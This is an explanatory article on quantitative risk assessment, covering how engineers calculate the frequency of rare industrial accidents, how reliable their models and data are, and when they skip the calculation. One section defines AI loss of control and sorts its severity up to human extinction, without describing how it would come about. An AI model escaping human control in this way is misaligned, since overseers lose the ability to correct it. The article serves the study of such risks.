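# When to put numbers on catastrophic risks and when to call them unquantifiable

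## What does it mean to give a catastrophic risk a number?

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) means estimating in numbers how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. Engineers use it for refineries, chemical plants and nuclear reactors (the nuclear industry calls it probabilistic risk assessment), and some researchers now want the developers of advanced AI to use it too. The results inform decisions about whether to build a plant, how close to houses to put it, and how much to spend on safeguards.

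Disasters that have never happened are the hardest to put a number on. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant asks an assessor how likely it is that a new type of storage tank will explode and kill people outside the plant. No tank of this type has ever exploded. The assessor could give a single figure, such as one explosion in 10,000 years of operation, or a range, such as one in 1,000 years to one in a million. She could also use a word, such as "remote", or decline to estimate the likelihood and explain why. Anyone assessing the chance of a catastrophe from AI has the same options, and specialists disagree sharply about which is defensible.

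Some of that disagreement is about words. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recalled that the newly formed Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and advised authors to choose their own definitions and explain them.

### Risk as the answer to three questions

The definition that engineers and AI researchers both cite comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about a risk, on their account, is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. One answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the full list:

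R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

This differs from the popular formula "risk is probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A one-in-ten chance of killing one person and a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 10,000 people both give 0.1 expected deaths, but hardly anybody would treat them as the same problem. To keep probability and consequence separate, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. This produces a curve that falls from the chance of at least one death to the much smaller chance of at least 10,000. Kaplan and Garrick identified the risk with the whole curve because a single number loses too much information.

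The list of scenarios is never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, objected that it could not include accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but argued that this didn't count against reactors in particular, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding a category called "other" and using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet.

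A record of 1,000 plant-years without an unforeseen accident nearly rules out a high accident rate but barely distinguishes between low ones. If such accidents happened once in 100 plant-years on average, the probability of this record would be about 0.005%. It would be about 90% if they happened once in 10,000 plant-years, and 99.9% if they happened once in a million. Anyone who favors one in a million over one in 10,000 must therefore be relying on something else, such as knowledge of the design or a prior opinion.

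### Two meanings of probability

The middle term of the triplet is a probability, and philosophers still dispute what probabilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* discusses what could make everyday claims such as "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" true. Two interpretations matter for risk assessment. A probability can be a long-run frequency, which is the share of trials in which an event occurs, or a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is, or ought to be, given the evidence. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the first meaning and "probability" for the second, and thought that the two schools had misunderstood each other for 200 years.

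Frequencies can be measured, at least in principle, but degrees of belief need a scale, and Kaplan and Garrick built one from a lottery. A blindfolded person draws a coupon from a well-mixed basket of 1,000, numbered 1 to 1,000. Kaplan and Garrick define a probability of 0.632 as that person's confidence that the coupon will be number 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow is reporting the same confidence, so the listener knows exactly what the figure means even though the horse will run that race only once.

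Kaplan's example of a one-off event is a mission to Mars. A particular mission happens only once, so nobody can count how often it succeeds. An engineer may know how often similar rockets have failed, and she should use that knowledge, but the frequency describes a class of launches, and she must still judge how closely this mission resembles the class. If she gives this mission a 90% chance of success, the 90% can only be a degree of belief. (Some philosophers think single events have a physical chance of their own, but nobody can measure that chance from one launch.) The first catastrophe from advanced AI would also be a one-off event.

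Degrees of belief need not be arbitrary. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with the same total background knowledge must assign the same probability. But Jaynes had idealised reasoners in mind. Two human experts never share all their background knowledge, and neither could write it all down for the other to check.

### Chance, ignorance and disagreement

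The two meanings can be combined. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, described two observers of an urn of red and black balls. The first knows that there are three red balls for every black one, while the second knows only that both colours are present. The first still cannot predict the next ball, because the draw varies by chance, and studying the urn further will not help. The second faces the same chance variation plus epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could in principle be reduced, here by counting the balls. Kaplan and Garrick combine the two meanings by drawing a probability curve over a frequency. An assessor who does this might be 90% confident that the tank will explode no more often than once in 10,000 years.

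Uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Historical data are scarce, and outside researchers often have no access to the models' internal parameters. Even developers have no blueprint of a system's logic, because an optimisation procedure produced it. Touzet and colleagues expect this ignorance to last as long as developers build AI in the present way, so although the uncertainty is reducible in principle, that may not much help somebody who has to decide this year.

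Knight, an American economist, used the urn to illustrate a larger distinction. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as in fire insurance. Champagne makers lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as a cost like any other. He used "uncertainty" for situations so close to unique that nobody can assemble a group of similar instances. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory faces this kind of uncertainty, so he makes an estimate and then estimates how good that estimate is.

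Knight's text gives less support than expected to people who cite his distinction when they refuse to give numbers. He insisted that people do form probability judgments about unique cases. He treated the perfectly uniform group and the wholly unique case as ideal extremes, with every gradation between them. He also held that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a decision about a single, isolated case. Most decisions are not isolated in this sense, because good and bad luck offset each other over a lifetime, but he made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. Decisions that stake a whole society seem to fall under the same exception, on a larger scale.

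Deep uncertainty is a later and broader idea. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, from the American policy research institute RAND, applies the term when decision-makers cannot say, or cannot agree, how probable future events are or which model best links actions to their results. Knight's two observers agree that they are looking at an urn, but people facing deep uncertainty may not agree on what process produces the outcomes. In that case, there is no agreed quantity that better data could help them estimate.

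### Four things "unquantifiable" can mean

A person who calls a risk unquantifiable may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Calling a catastrophic risk unquantifiable can mean that it has no probability. Knight came close to this claim when he wrote that the idea of an objectively measurable probability is "simply inapplicable" to most business decisions. Whether he was right depends on whether anyone can assemble a class of sufficiently similar cases and, more fundamentally, on what one takes a probability to be, so more data about the particular decision would not settle the matter. The claim is plausible for a first catastrophe of any kind if probabilities are frequencies, but hard to sustain if they are degrees of belief, because people plainly have such beliefs, as Knight agreed. Kaplan and Garrick treat scarce data, the usual objection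 to using probability, as the reason to use it, since with plentiful data statistics would be enough.

The charge that a probability exists but nobody can estimate it reliably is empirical. The relevant evidence is how earlier estimates compared with events, whether anyone has tested the model in the range where the analyst uses it, and how well calibrated the estimators are, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Kaplan gives an example from toxicology. A laboratory gives 100 mice a low dose of a chemical and none of them falls ill. The result rules out a high rate of illness, but finding the true rate among the very low ones would take thousands of mice. Kaplan concluded that the analyst should use a very broad probability curve in the decision. Stirling would object. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* reports his 2007 position that risk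 assessment without strong knowledge of the probabilities is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading. The two could agree about what the mouse experiment shows and still disagree about whether a very wide answer informs the person who receives it or lends false authority to a guess.

Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel count experts' inability to agree on a probability among the uncertainties that probabilities cannot handle, alongside doubt about the structure of the model. To test whether experts really cannot agree, one has to ask them, let them exchange their evidence, and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, it came from unequal information. If it persists, it may come from rival models or different starting assumptions, and it is worth finding out which. Either way, the disagreement is a fact about a group of people at a certain date. It does not show that all of them are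 wrong, and a unanimous panel can also be badly mistaken.

The evidence for claiming that a number would not help a decision comes almost entirely from the choice itself, not the hazard. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would certainly prevent an explosion costing $1 billion. Judged by expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the yearly probability of the explosion exceeds one in 1,000. If all credible estimates lie between one in 100 and one in ten, the owner should buy it, and refining the estimates would not change that. If they run from one in a million to one in ten, the choice depends on where in that range the probability lies, which nobody knows. Lempert recommends starting with the decision in general. The analyst takes a proposed strategy, asks how sensitive the decision is to future conditions, and looks for strategies that hold up better, instead of predicting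 first and acting on the prediction. Someone who claims that a number would not help usually still needs rough numbers to show that no plausible probability would reverse the choice. She can do without them only where something else decides the matter, such as a law that requires the safeguard whatever the odds.

### From a word to a full distribution

Between refusal and a precise figure there are several stopping places. A qualitative assessment, as Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes it, gives its result in adjectives, while a quantitative one can give a probability distribution over outcomes. Touzet and colleagues place semi-quantitative methods in between. Their example is the UK's National Risk Register, a government list that compares threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks by plotting each on a grid of likelihood and impact categories. For the storage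 tank, the possible answers might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Form of answer | Example | What the owner still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal description | "An explosion is a remote possibility" | What frequency the assessor means by "remote" |
| Ranked category | Likelihood 2 on a scale of 5 | Where in the category the tank falls, and how wide the category is |
| Order of magnitude | About once in 10,000 years, give or take a factor of ten | Whether the assessor leans towards the high or the low side |
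| Interval | Between once in 1,000 and once in 1,000,000 years | Which values inside the interval are more credible |
| Full distribution | 5% chance that the frequency is above once in 1,000 years, 50% that it is above once in 20,000, and so on | Whether the model and the judgments behind the curve are sound |

The lower rows are more useful to the owner only if the assessor knows enough to fill them in. Some theorists stop at the interval on principle and treat the probability itself as imprecise.

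All of these can be absolute estimates, which give a figure or label for the risk itself. An assessor can also give a relative estimate, for example that one tank design carries four times the risk of another. Analysts had adopted relative estimates because they had little confidence in the separate figures for each design. Kaplan and Garrick disliked this approach and preferred to compare the two designs' full families of curves, which show the uncertainty.

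### Catastrophe and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, though authors define the threshold differently, by deaths, economic damage or whether humanity survives. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a "probability of catastrophe" is the height of the risk curve at one chosen level of damage, so it means little until the author names that level. A forecaster can give 10% for a disaster of national scale and 1% for human extinction without contradiction. The probability also needs a period, because the chance of a disaster by 2030 and the chance by 2100 are different quantities.

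One route to such harm is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. This definition is close to the one in the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the Singapore definition with others and found no agreement, notably on whether people could recover control. The International AI Safety Report also describes a loss with no clear way back, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still. Read literally, it covers a system that operates beyond the scope its developers intended, even if someone switches it off a minute later. The same forecaster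 could therefore give loss of control a probability many times higher under the bill's definition than under the Singapore one.

Stix and colleagues sort the cases by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. "Deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. They decline to estimate how likely any particular scenario is, but they call it "highly unlikely" that society will never face a loss-of-control threat. That phrase expresses a probability in words, and a reader cannot tell whether it means one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

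## How does the process industry calculate the risk of a rare accident?

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) estimates the frequency of a rare accident, such as the explosion of a storage tank that has never exploded, from more common failures that engineers can count, such as valves sticking, pumps stopping and operators missing alarms. Engineers in nuclear power, aerospace and defence developed the technique because their new designs had no accident record, and chemical companies later adapted it. *A Manager's Guide to Quantitative Risk Assessment* (Arendt, Lorenzo and Lusby, 1989) explained it to members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body.

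A quantitative risk assessment (QRA) has four steps. The assessor identifies the hazards, estimates how often each accident would happen, estimates the harm it would do, and presents the results in a form a manager can use. A study of one storage vessel might take days or weeks, while a study of a process unit that cost $50 million at 1989 prices might take one to three person-years.

### Listing what can go wrong

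Hazard identification produces a list of possible accidents from the plant's drawings, the properties of its chemicals and the knowledge of the people who run it. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through the design and asks what would happen if, for example, the pressure in a pipe were higher than intended. In an example that Arendt and colleagues reprint, the team noticed that somebody might mistakenly close a valve while a pump was running, which would expose the transfer line to the pump's full pressure. The team recommended checking the line's pressure rating, slowing the control valve and fitting extra gauges. Operators and maintenance staff have to take part because only they know the equipment's actual condition.

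Any accident missing from the list in effect gets a frequency of zero. Gotti and Carluccio (2023), in *Quantitative Risk Assessment*, describe a refinery study whose analysts assumed that liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) was the most dangerous thing on the site. The analysts included leaks from LPG vessels, pipes and hoses but left out overfilled tanks, runaway reactions, toxic gas clouds and fires spreading from the rest of the refinery. Gotti and Carluccio, who work for a safety consultancy, add that releases caused by upsets in the process can be many times more frequent than the ordinary pipe leaks that such studies count.

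### Estimating how often it happens

If an accident has happened often enough, the assessor can take its frequency from the record. Most accidents in a quantitative risk assessment (QRA) are too rare for that, so she breaks them into steps with an event tree, which starts with an initial fault and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. To draw the tree, she needs to know how often the fault occurs, which safeguards respond to it and in what order, and how reliable each one is.

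The tree in Arendt and colleagues' guide concerns a chemical reactor that loses its cooling about twice a year. When this happens, the feed of raw material should shut off, which it does with probability 0.9. If it does not, an emergency system should dump the reactor's contents, which it does with probability 0.95. Multiplying along each branch gives three outcomes:

| Does the feed shut off? | Does the dump work? | Calculation | Events a year | Result |
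|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | 2 × 0.9 | 1.8 | Hours of lost production |
| No | Yes | 2 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.19 | Days of lost production |
| No | No | 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.01 | Severe damage and months of lost production |

The three frequencies add up to the two cooling failures a year at the start of the tree, as they should. The calculation gives a severe accident frequency of 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years on average, without anyone having to observe one.

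Small changes in the reliability of the safeguards can change this result considerably. If the feed shuts off 80% of the time instead of 90%, the probability that it fails to shut off doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The frequency of the severe accident also doubles, to 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years.

The multiplication is also correct only if 0.05 is the probability that the dump fails *when the cooling and the feed shut-off have already failed*, which may be much higher than its failure rate in a routine test. Suppose that one cooling failure in 50 comes from a power cut that also disables both safeguards. Power cuts alone would then cause 0.04 severe accidents a year, bringing the total to about 0.05, or one in 20 years. Engineers call the loss of several safeguards to one event a common-cause failure and have separate methods for finding it.

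If nobody has counted how often the dump fails, the assessor can estimate it with a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backwards to its causes. Logic gates combine the causes. At an AND gate every cause must occur, so she multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. At an OR gate any one cause is enough, so she adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap. In an example with invented figures, the dump has two valves, either of which can empty the reactor, and each sticks independently with probability 0.1. Both stick with probability 0.01. The dump also fails if the signal to open never arrives, which has a probability of 0.04. Combining these at an OR gate gives a failure probability of just under 0.05, the figure in the event tree. The fault tree also shows that a third valve would barely help, because most failures come from the signal.

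### Where the failure rates come from

The probabilities at the bottom of a fault tree come from maintenance files, operating logs, the memories of staff and industry-wide databases. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, publishes one collection of failure rates, *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017), which it uses when it advises on building near hazardous sites. Its normal figure for catastrophic failure of a pressurised chlorine tank is two per million vessel-years, where a vessel-year is one tank in service for one year.

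A failure rate may rest on little observation, as HSE's figure for LPG tanks shows. An industry survey in 1983 found no catastrophic failures in 280,000 vessel-years, and HSE's analysts concluded that the rate was below 2.5 per million vessel-years. But the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 50% if the true rate were 2.5 per million, and about 25% if it were five per million. An update that assumed no failures up to 1992 lowered the estimate to 0.94 per million, but HSE kept a rate of two per million, partly because 95% of the tanks held less than a tonne and larger ones might behave differently.

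Other entries are based on calculation or judgment. HSE's rates for small storage tanks come from a fault tree in which corrosion was an important cause of the worst failures, so HSE advises caution in applying them to plastic tanks. HSE staff worked out many of its general rates in the early 1980s for chlorine plants. Assessors now start from these rates for other pressure vessels, and a specialist adjusts them for the site. To estimate how often one bursting tank would destroy its neighbour, HSE assumes that half of the bursts would drive the tank into the next one and that a quarter of those impacts would burst the second tank. This gives one-eighth of the original failure rate, a figure HSE calls "very much an estimate".

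Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the population of equipment in which they occurred. In its review *Offshore accident and failure frequency data sources*, HSE asks compilers of failure data to report both. It recommends several sources for oil and gas platforms, including its own database of hydrocarbon releases and a blowout database from the Norwegian institute SINTEF. Failure data can also become outdated. HSE calculates pipeline failure rates partly from operating experience, and its historical rates were more than ten years old by the time it commissioned the *Update of pipeline failure rates for land use planning assessments*.

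An assessor who has no data from her own plant must therefore choose from a published range. Gotti and Carluccio quote a Dutch handbook whose upper figure for leaks from small pipes is 100 times its lower one. Whichever she picks feeds straight through the multiplication to the final answer. (How far leak data have been wrong in practice is a matter for the next section but one.)

### Estimating the harm

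Consequence assessment calculates how much material escapes from a hole in a vessel and how fast, where it travels, what concentration of gas or how much heat or blast reaches people, and how many of them it injures or kills. The assessor needs the size of the hole, the pressure and properties of the chemical, the weather, the terrain, and the number of people present. In one of Arendt and colleagues' examples, hydrogen cyanide escapes during unloading under unfavorable conditions. In the model, an estimated 485 people outside the plant breathe a concentration above the level at which an hour's exposure could leave some of them unable to protect themselves.

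An error in one chemical property can remove a hazard from the results. Gotti and Carluccio describe a study whose analysts copied formaldehyde's vapour pressure, which governs how readily it evaporates, from a supplier's safety sheet. The sheet listed 133 pascals, while an International Labour Organization reference listed 2,400 pascals for a 37% solution. The model produced almost no toxic cloud with the lower value but a dangerous area around the leak with the higher one.

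### What makes a model validated

A model is validated when people have checked its predictions against experiments or real events in the range where they use it. The US Department of Homeland Security led a major test of models of heavy gas clouds, the Jack Rabbit II programme, at an army proving ground in 2015 and 2016 (Fox, Hanna and colleagues, 2022, *Overview of the Jack Rabbit II (JR II) Field Experiments*). In each of nine trials, the team released between 5 and 20 tons of chlorine over flat desert sand.

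Scientists in seven countries then ran 17 widely used models with the same figures for the weather and the amount released. *Results of comparisons of the predictions of 17 dense gas dispersion models* (Mazzola, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) compares the predictions with measurements from three of the trials, at distances from 200 metres to 11 kilometres. The models generally came within a factor of two of the highest concentration measured at each distance, which specialists regard as adequate. But at any given distance, the highest prediction was about 30 times the lowest, and only five or six models had consistently small errors. The measurements were also imperfect, partly because some of the sensors saturated. *DRIFT dispersion model predictions for the Jack Rabbit II model inter-comparison exercise* reports that DRIFT, a model that HSE uses, met the usual acceptance criteria when the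 comparison used the more reliable data.

These conditions favoured the models, because the modellers knew how much chlorine had escaped and what the wind conditions were. Anyone assessing a future accident has to assume both. Gotti and Carluccio put the uncertainty in consequence modelling at 20% to 40%, which looks optimistic compared with a factor of two on flat ground with known inputs. Arendt and colleagues, writing three decades before the Jack Rabbit results, thought estimates could vary by orders of magnitude.

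A model's success in the desert is also weak evidence that it will work in a wood or a valley. Plants and rich soil absorb chlorine, but sand absorbs hardly any, and Mazzola and colleagues warn that absorption could be significant elsewhere. A model that ignored it would tend to exaggerate the danger downwind. Terrain can have the opposite effect, causing a model to understate the danger. In February 2020 a landslide broke a carbon dioxide pipeline about a mile from the village of Satartia, Mississippi. The gas is heavier than air, and in light winds it flowed downhill and along a gully into the village. The authorities evacuated about 200 people, and 45 sought hospital treatment, though nobody died.

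According to ExxonMobil's *CO2 Pipeline Incident Near Satartia, MS* (2025), "industry-standard dispersion analysis" had not predicted that a release would affect the village. (ExxonMobil merged with the pipeline's operator, Denbury, in 2023.) The US pipeline regulator's *Failure Investigation Report* (PHMSA, 2022) lists Denbury's underestimate as a contributing factor in the accident. Because the model had left Satartia out, Denbury had held no emergency drills with the local responders. Twenty-four minutes after the rupture, the responders checked a National Weather Service model that used local weather data, and it showed the gas moving directly towards the village. Denbury later added computational fluid dynamics, a more detailed method that can model how gas moves over the actual terrain.

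The frequency half of a QRA is much harder to test. Engineers can release chlorine in a desert, but they would have to watch one reactor for several centuries, or several hundred similar ones for years, to check whether the reactor's severe accident happens 0.01 times a year. Arendt and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify probabilistic failure models. Tests of individual valves and sensors help, but they do not show that the tree contains every route to the accident or that its branches are independent. An engineer who says that a QRA rests on validated models can usually mean only the models of what happens after something breaks.

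### Presenting the results

The simplest summary is the expected number of deaths a year. The assessor multiplies each accident's frequency by the number of people it would kill and adds up the products. She can also draw an F-N curve, which is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage. For each number N, it gives the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. A plant with only three possible accidents might look like this (again with invented figures):

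| Accident | Frequency per year | Deaths (N) | Expected deaths per year | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01101 |
| Explosion | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00101 |
| Toxic cloud | 0.00001 | 500 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

The total is 0.025 expected deaths a year. The toxic cloud contributes only a fifth of that, but it is the only accident at the far end of the curve. Companies and regulators often draw straight lines on the same graph to mark how much risk they will tolerate. In an example from *Understand Your Vulnerabilities with Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2016), a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the plant's curve exceeds the upper limit and would still exceed it with the safeguards the company was considering.

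A resident who wants to know the risk at a particular location can consult a map of individual risk. To make one, the assessor calculates the yearly chance of death at many points around the plant and joins points of equal risk into contours. By convention, as AIChE explains, the assessor assumes that a person stands outdoors at each point 24 hours a day and does nothing to escape. The number of people who live there does not affect the contours.

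Individual risk can mislead a planner. In a case from Gotti and Carluccio, it was about 209 in a million a year at some public buildings with 200 occupants, 23 times the nine in a million in a residential area with 5,000 people. But the total harm was about the same, because multiplying by the number of people gives 0.042 expected casualties a year for the buildings and 0.045 for the residential area. Gotti and Carluccio also show a commercial building whose designers had fitted its outline exactly to a risk contour, as if the danger stopped at the line. Because the failure rates and the gas model were uncertain, the real contour could easily have run through the middle of the shop floor or well short of it.

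### Absolute and relative estimates

All of these are absolute estimates, which a company needs if it wants to compare a plant with a risk threshold. A relative estimate may be enough for choosing between designs. Arendt and colleagues give the example of three designs for making the same product, where A has 8 expected deaths a year, B has 2 and C has 40. Dividing each figure by A's shows that B has a quarter of A's risk and C has five times as much.

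The ratios can be right even when the scores are badly wrong. If the failure rates used for all three designs are ten times too low, the true scores are 80, 20 and 400, but the ratios are the same. Sometimes the assessor can skip the absolute figures. In another of the guide's examples, system B moves hazardous material twice as often as system A but could release only a third as much in one accident. If harm is proportional to the amount released, B's risk is two-thirds of A's.

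Errors cancel only if they affect every option equally. Suppose nearly all of design B's risk comes from a new kind of valve that fails ten times as often as the assessor thought. B's true score is then about 20 while A's is still 8, and the company has picked the wrong design. Differences between analysts can also lead to the wrong choice. Arendt and colleagues describe an exercise in which several expert teams analysed identical systems using a common database, and their failure probabilities differed by orders of magnitude. When the organisers coached the teams to make similar assumptions, the results came within a factor of five of each other. A comparison is therefore more reliable when one team assesses all the options together than when a company compares a new study with an old one.

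Arendt and colleagues recommend relative estimates wherever they are sufficient, because managers can use them without having to defend the absolute numbers. But a manager who relies only on ratios cannot tell whether all three designs exceed the company's risk threshold, or when further safety spending is no longer worthwhile.

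## When does the process industry leave the calculation out?

Engineers usually leave out quantitative risk assessment (QRA) when they can make the decision without it, or when it would cost more than the answer is worth. There seems to be no published rule for skipping the calculation whenever they lack validated models or input data. Arendt and colleagues, whose 1989 guide includes a decision tree for this choice, even recommend QRA for some plants because the company has little experience with them.

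### Reasons for skipping it

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) in 1985. In its *Guidelines for Chemical Process Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2000), CCPS says that companies cannot carry out an in-depth quantitative risk analysis (QRA) for most of the industry's plants and equipment. It gives four reasons: the list of possible accidents is endless, the data are insufficient, resources are limited and the results are inherently uncertain. A cash-flow forecast might be accurate to within 15%, while a QRA is typically uncertain by a factor of ten or more. CCPS still supports calculating risk, but it recommends choosing from a range of methods, from simple to complex, and using detailed studies "sparingly".

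CCPS also calls QRA futile unless the plant's managers are committed to safety and have programmes to support it. The calculation uses failure rates from well-run plants, which do not apply to a plant where nobody tests the relief valves or repairs the alarms.

Other engineers put more weight on the time, effort and coordination that a complete QRA takes. *Skip the QRA?* (2022), a paper for an AIChE conference, gives this as the reason for skipping one, and compares QRA with less demanding tools, such as ranking the risks or modelling only the consequences.

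Pettitt and Ramsden, in *QRA*, tell engineers to ask whether QRA is the best tool before they start. Both are consultants who think the technique is useful, but they say that many companies commission a study only to tick a box. One of their examples is a gas plant in a desert, where there is plenty of room to put offices and control rooms far from the hazardous equipment. The designers only need to know how far a fire or explosion could reach. Many refineries have also gone without a QRA, because engineers already know what an accident in each type of unit can do. In a refinery, Pettitt and Ramsden would use QRA only for the unit that uses hydrogen fluoride to make petrol components. A cloud of this gas can travel so far that distance may not solve the problem, and the company has to compare other ways of reducing the risk.

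This guidance is advisory, so an engineer who goes against it breaks a rule only if her employer or a regulator has made it mandatory. CCPS disclaims responsibility for how people use its guidelines and leaves legal liability with the user. Arendt and colleagues expect managers to adapt the decision tree to their own companies.

### The 1989 decision tree

The decision tree has ten steps. Arendt and Lorenzo kept the chapter on deciding whether to use QRA when they updated the guide in 2000 as *Evaluating Process Safety in the Chemical Industry*. In the 1989 version, the manager works through these questions:

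| Step | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why do we need the information? | If a regulation or another special purpose calls for it, go straight to step 6. If it is for a decision, continue only if the decision justifies the expense |
| 2 | Is there a major hazard, such as an explosion or toxic release? | If not, qualitative methods may be enough |
| 3 | Do we have plenty of relevant experience? | If so, we may not need QRA |
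| 4 | Could the consequences be large? | If so, and experience is lacking, this favours QRA |
| 5 | Do we expect frequent accidents? | This can justify QRA by itself |
| 6 and 7 | Do we need frequencies, consequences or both? | Calculate only what we need |
| 8 | Would a relative estimate do? | Use one whenever possible |
| 9 | Do the results answer our question? | If so, report them |
| 10 | If not, would more analysis help? | If not, stop |

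Steps 2 to 5 do not include a check on whether the models are validated or the data are good enough. Before introducing the tree, Arendt and colleagues tell the manager to consider whether QRA can reasonably be expected to meet her needs, which would cover both problems. If she skips this, she discovers any such problems only at steps 9 and 10, after the analysts have done the work. She can then abandon the study, but Arendt and colleagues expect this only on "rare occasions".

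Under the legal exemption in step 1, a company may have to produce a number however poor its data are. By 1989, New Jersey and California already had laws requiring QRA. The guide's other example of a special purpose is a local committee that needs information about possible chemical releases to plan an evacuation. The manager skips the questions about experience and consequences in both cases.

If a company is free to choose, a lack of experience can count in favor of QRA at steps 3 and 4. The owner of the new type of storage tank that has never exploded has a major hazard, little experience and large possible consequences, so the tree leads to QRA. Arendt and colleagues' reason is that learning from experience is too dangerous when a rare accident would be catastrophic. If the same company were adding one more tank of a type it had used safely for decades, it would have far better data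 for a QRA but might not need one, because it would already know from experience much of what a QRA could show.

Steps 6 and 7 allow the manager to leave out half of the calculation. In one of the guide's examples, a company already knows that a runaway reaction would be disastrous, so its analysts estimate only how often the cooling and safety systems might fail. In another, a company is designing storage for a highly toxic chemical and believes its engineers have already found the best way to prevent a leak. Its analysts assume that the worst release happens, without estimating its probability, and calculate the effects to work out what emergency services the company needs.

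### When the data are missing

Arendt and colleagues write that lack of data alone should not be a "show-stopper", but also that "no amount of uncertainty analysis can help" if the data are sparse, the models are not very relevant or the study may be incomplete. These two statements are hard to reconcile at first.

The "show-stopper" remark is mainly about data from the plant itself. A company that has never recorded its pump failures can use industry databases and ask its maintenance staff. If these sources also provide little data, its engineers can often still use their judgment to compare two designs.

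The remark about uncertainty analysis concerns a step that follows the estimate, in which engineers vary the input figures within plausible ranges and see how far the answer moves. The reactor in the previous section loses its cooling twice a year, and its feed then fails to shut off one time in ten. If the engineers think the emergency dump fails between 2% and 10% of the time, they get a severe accident frequency between 0.004 and 0.02 a year. But if they have overlooked the power cuts that disable both safeguards, the true frequency is about 0.05 a year, well above that range, and varying the dump's failure rate would not reveal the omission.

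Similarly, in the exercise where several teams analysed the same system, their best estimates differed by much more than the uncertainty bounds some of them had calculated.

The two statements are therefore compatible, because engineers can go ahead with sparse data but cannot make up for the missing data by adding error bars. The manager receives a best estimate and a list of assumptions, and has to use judgment for the rest. How useful the estimate is to her depends on the kind of accident. Arendt and colleagues say that uncertainty can be as low as a few per cent when there are ample records of the main causes, as with engine failures that bring down aircraft, but can exceed a factor of 10 to 100 when rare catastrophes dominate the risk.

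An error of that size matters if it could put the true figure past the company's limit. Suppose a company will not accept an explosion more often than once in 1,000 years, and its analysts estimate once in 10,000 years. If they could be wrong by a factor of 100, the true figure might be once in 100 years, so the study has not shown that the plant meets the limit. An estimate of once in ten million years would meet the limit even with the same error. But this reasoning requires analysts to be confident that they are wrong by no more than a factor of 100, which they can't be if they may have missed an entire type of accident.

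Arendt and colleagues' advice makes most sense for new arrangements of familiar parts. They say that QRA is most effective once engineers have specified the design and there is some operating experience with similar systems. A new reactor built from ordinary valves and pumps meets this condition. If the reactor relies on a chemical process that nobody has run at full scale, there may be no data for the most important branch of its fault tree. An analyst would give the same answers at steps 3 and 4 for both reactors, but the case for calculating is much stronger for the one with familiar parts.

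### Leaving out a single factor

The closest thing to a rule against giving numbers that haven't been validated comes from layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified calculation that engineers often use in place of a full QRA. The analyst multiplies the frequency of a fault by each independent safeguard's probability of failure, usually rounded to a power of ten, and compares the result with the company's limit.

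Suppose a pressure surge happens once in ten years. The relief valve fails one time in 100, and an operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the surge one time in ten. The vessel then bursts 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company's limit for a fatal accident is one in 100,000 years, the company needs another safeguard that works nine times out of ten.

It could also reach the limit without installing anything. The analyst might say that the escaping gas has only a one-in-ten chance of igniting and multiply by another 0.1, a type of factor engineers call a conditional modifier. The originators of LOPA have always been reluctant to use such factors, according to Dowell and Massello (2026), who work for a process safety consultancy. Companies can periodically check how often faults happen and whether safeguards work, for example by testing the relief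 valve every year, but they cannot do this for the modifiers. To check the ignition figure, they would have to release gas in a working plant and see how often it caught fire.

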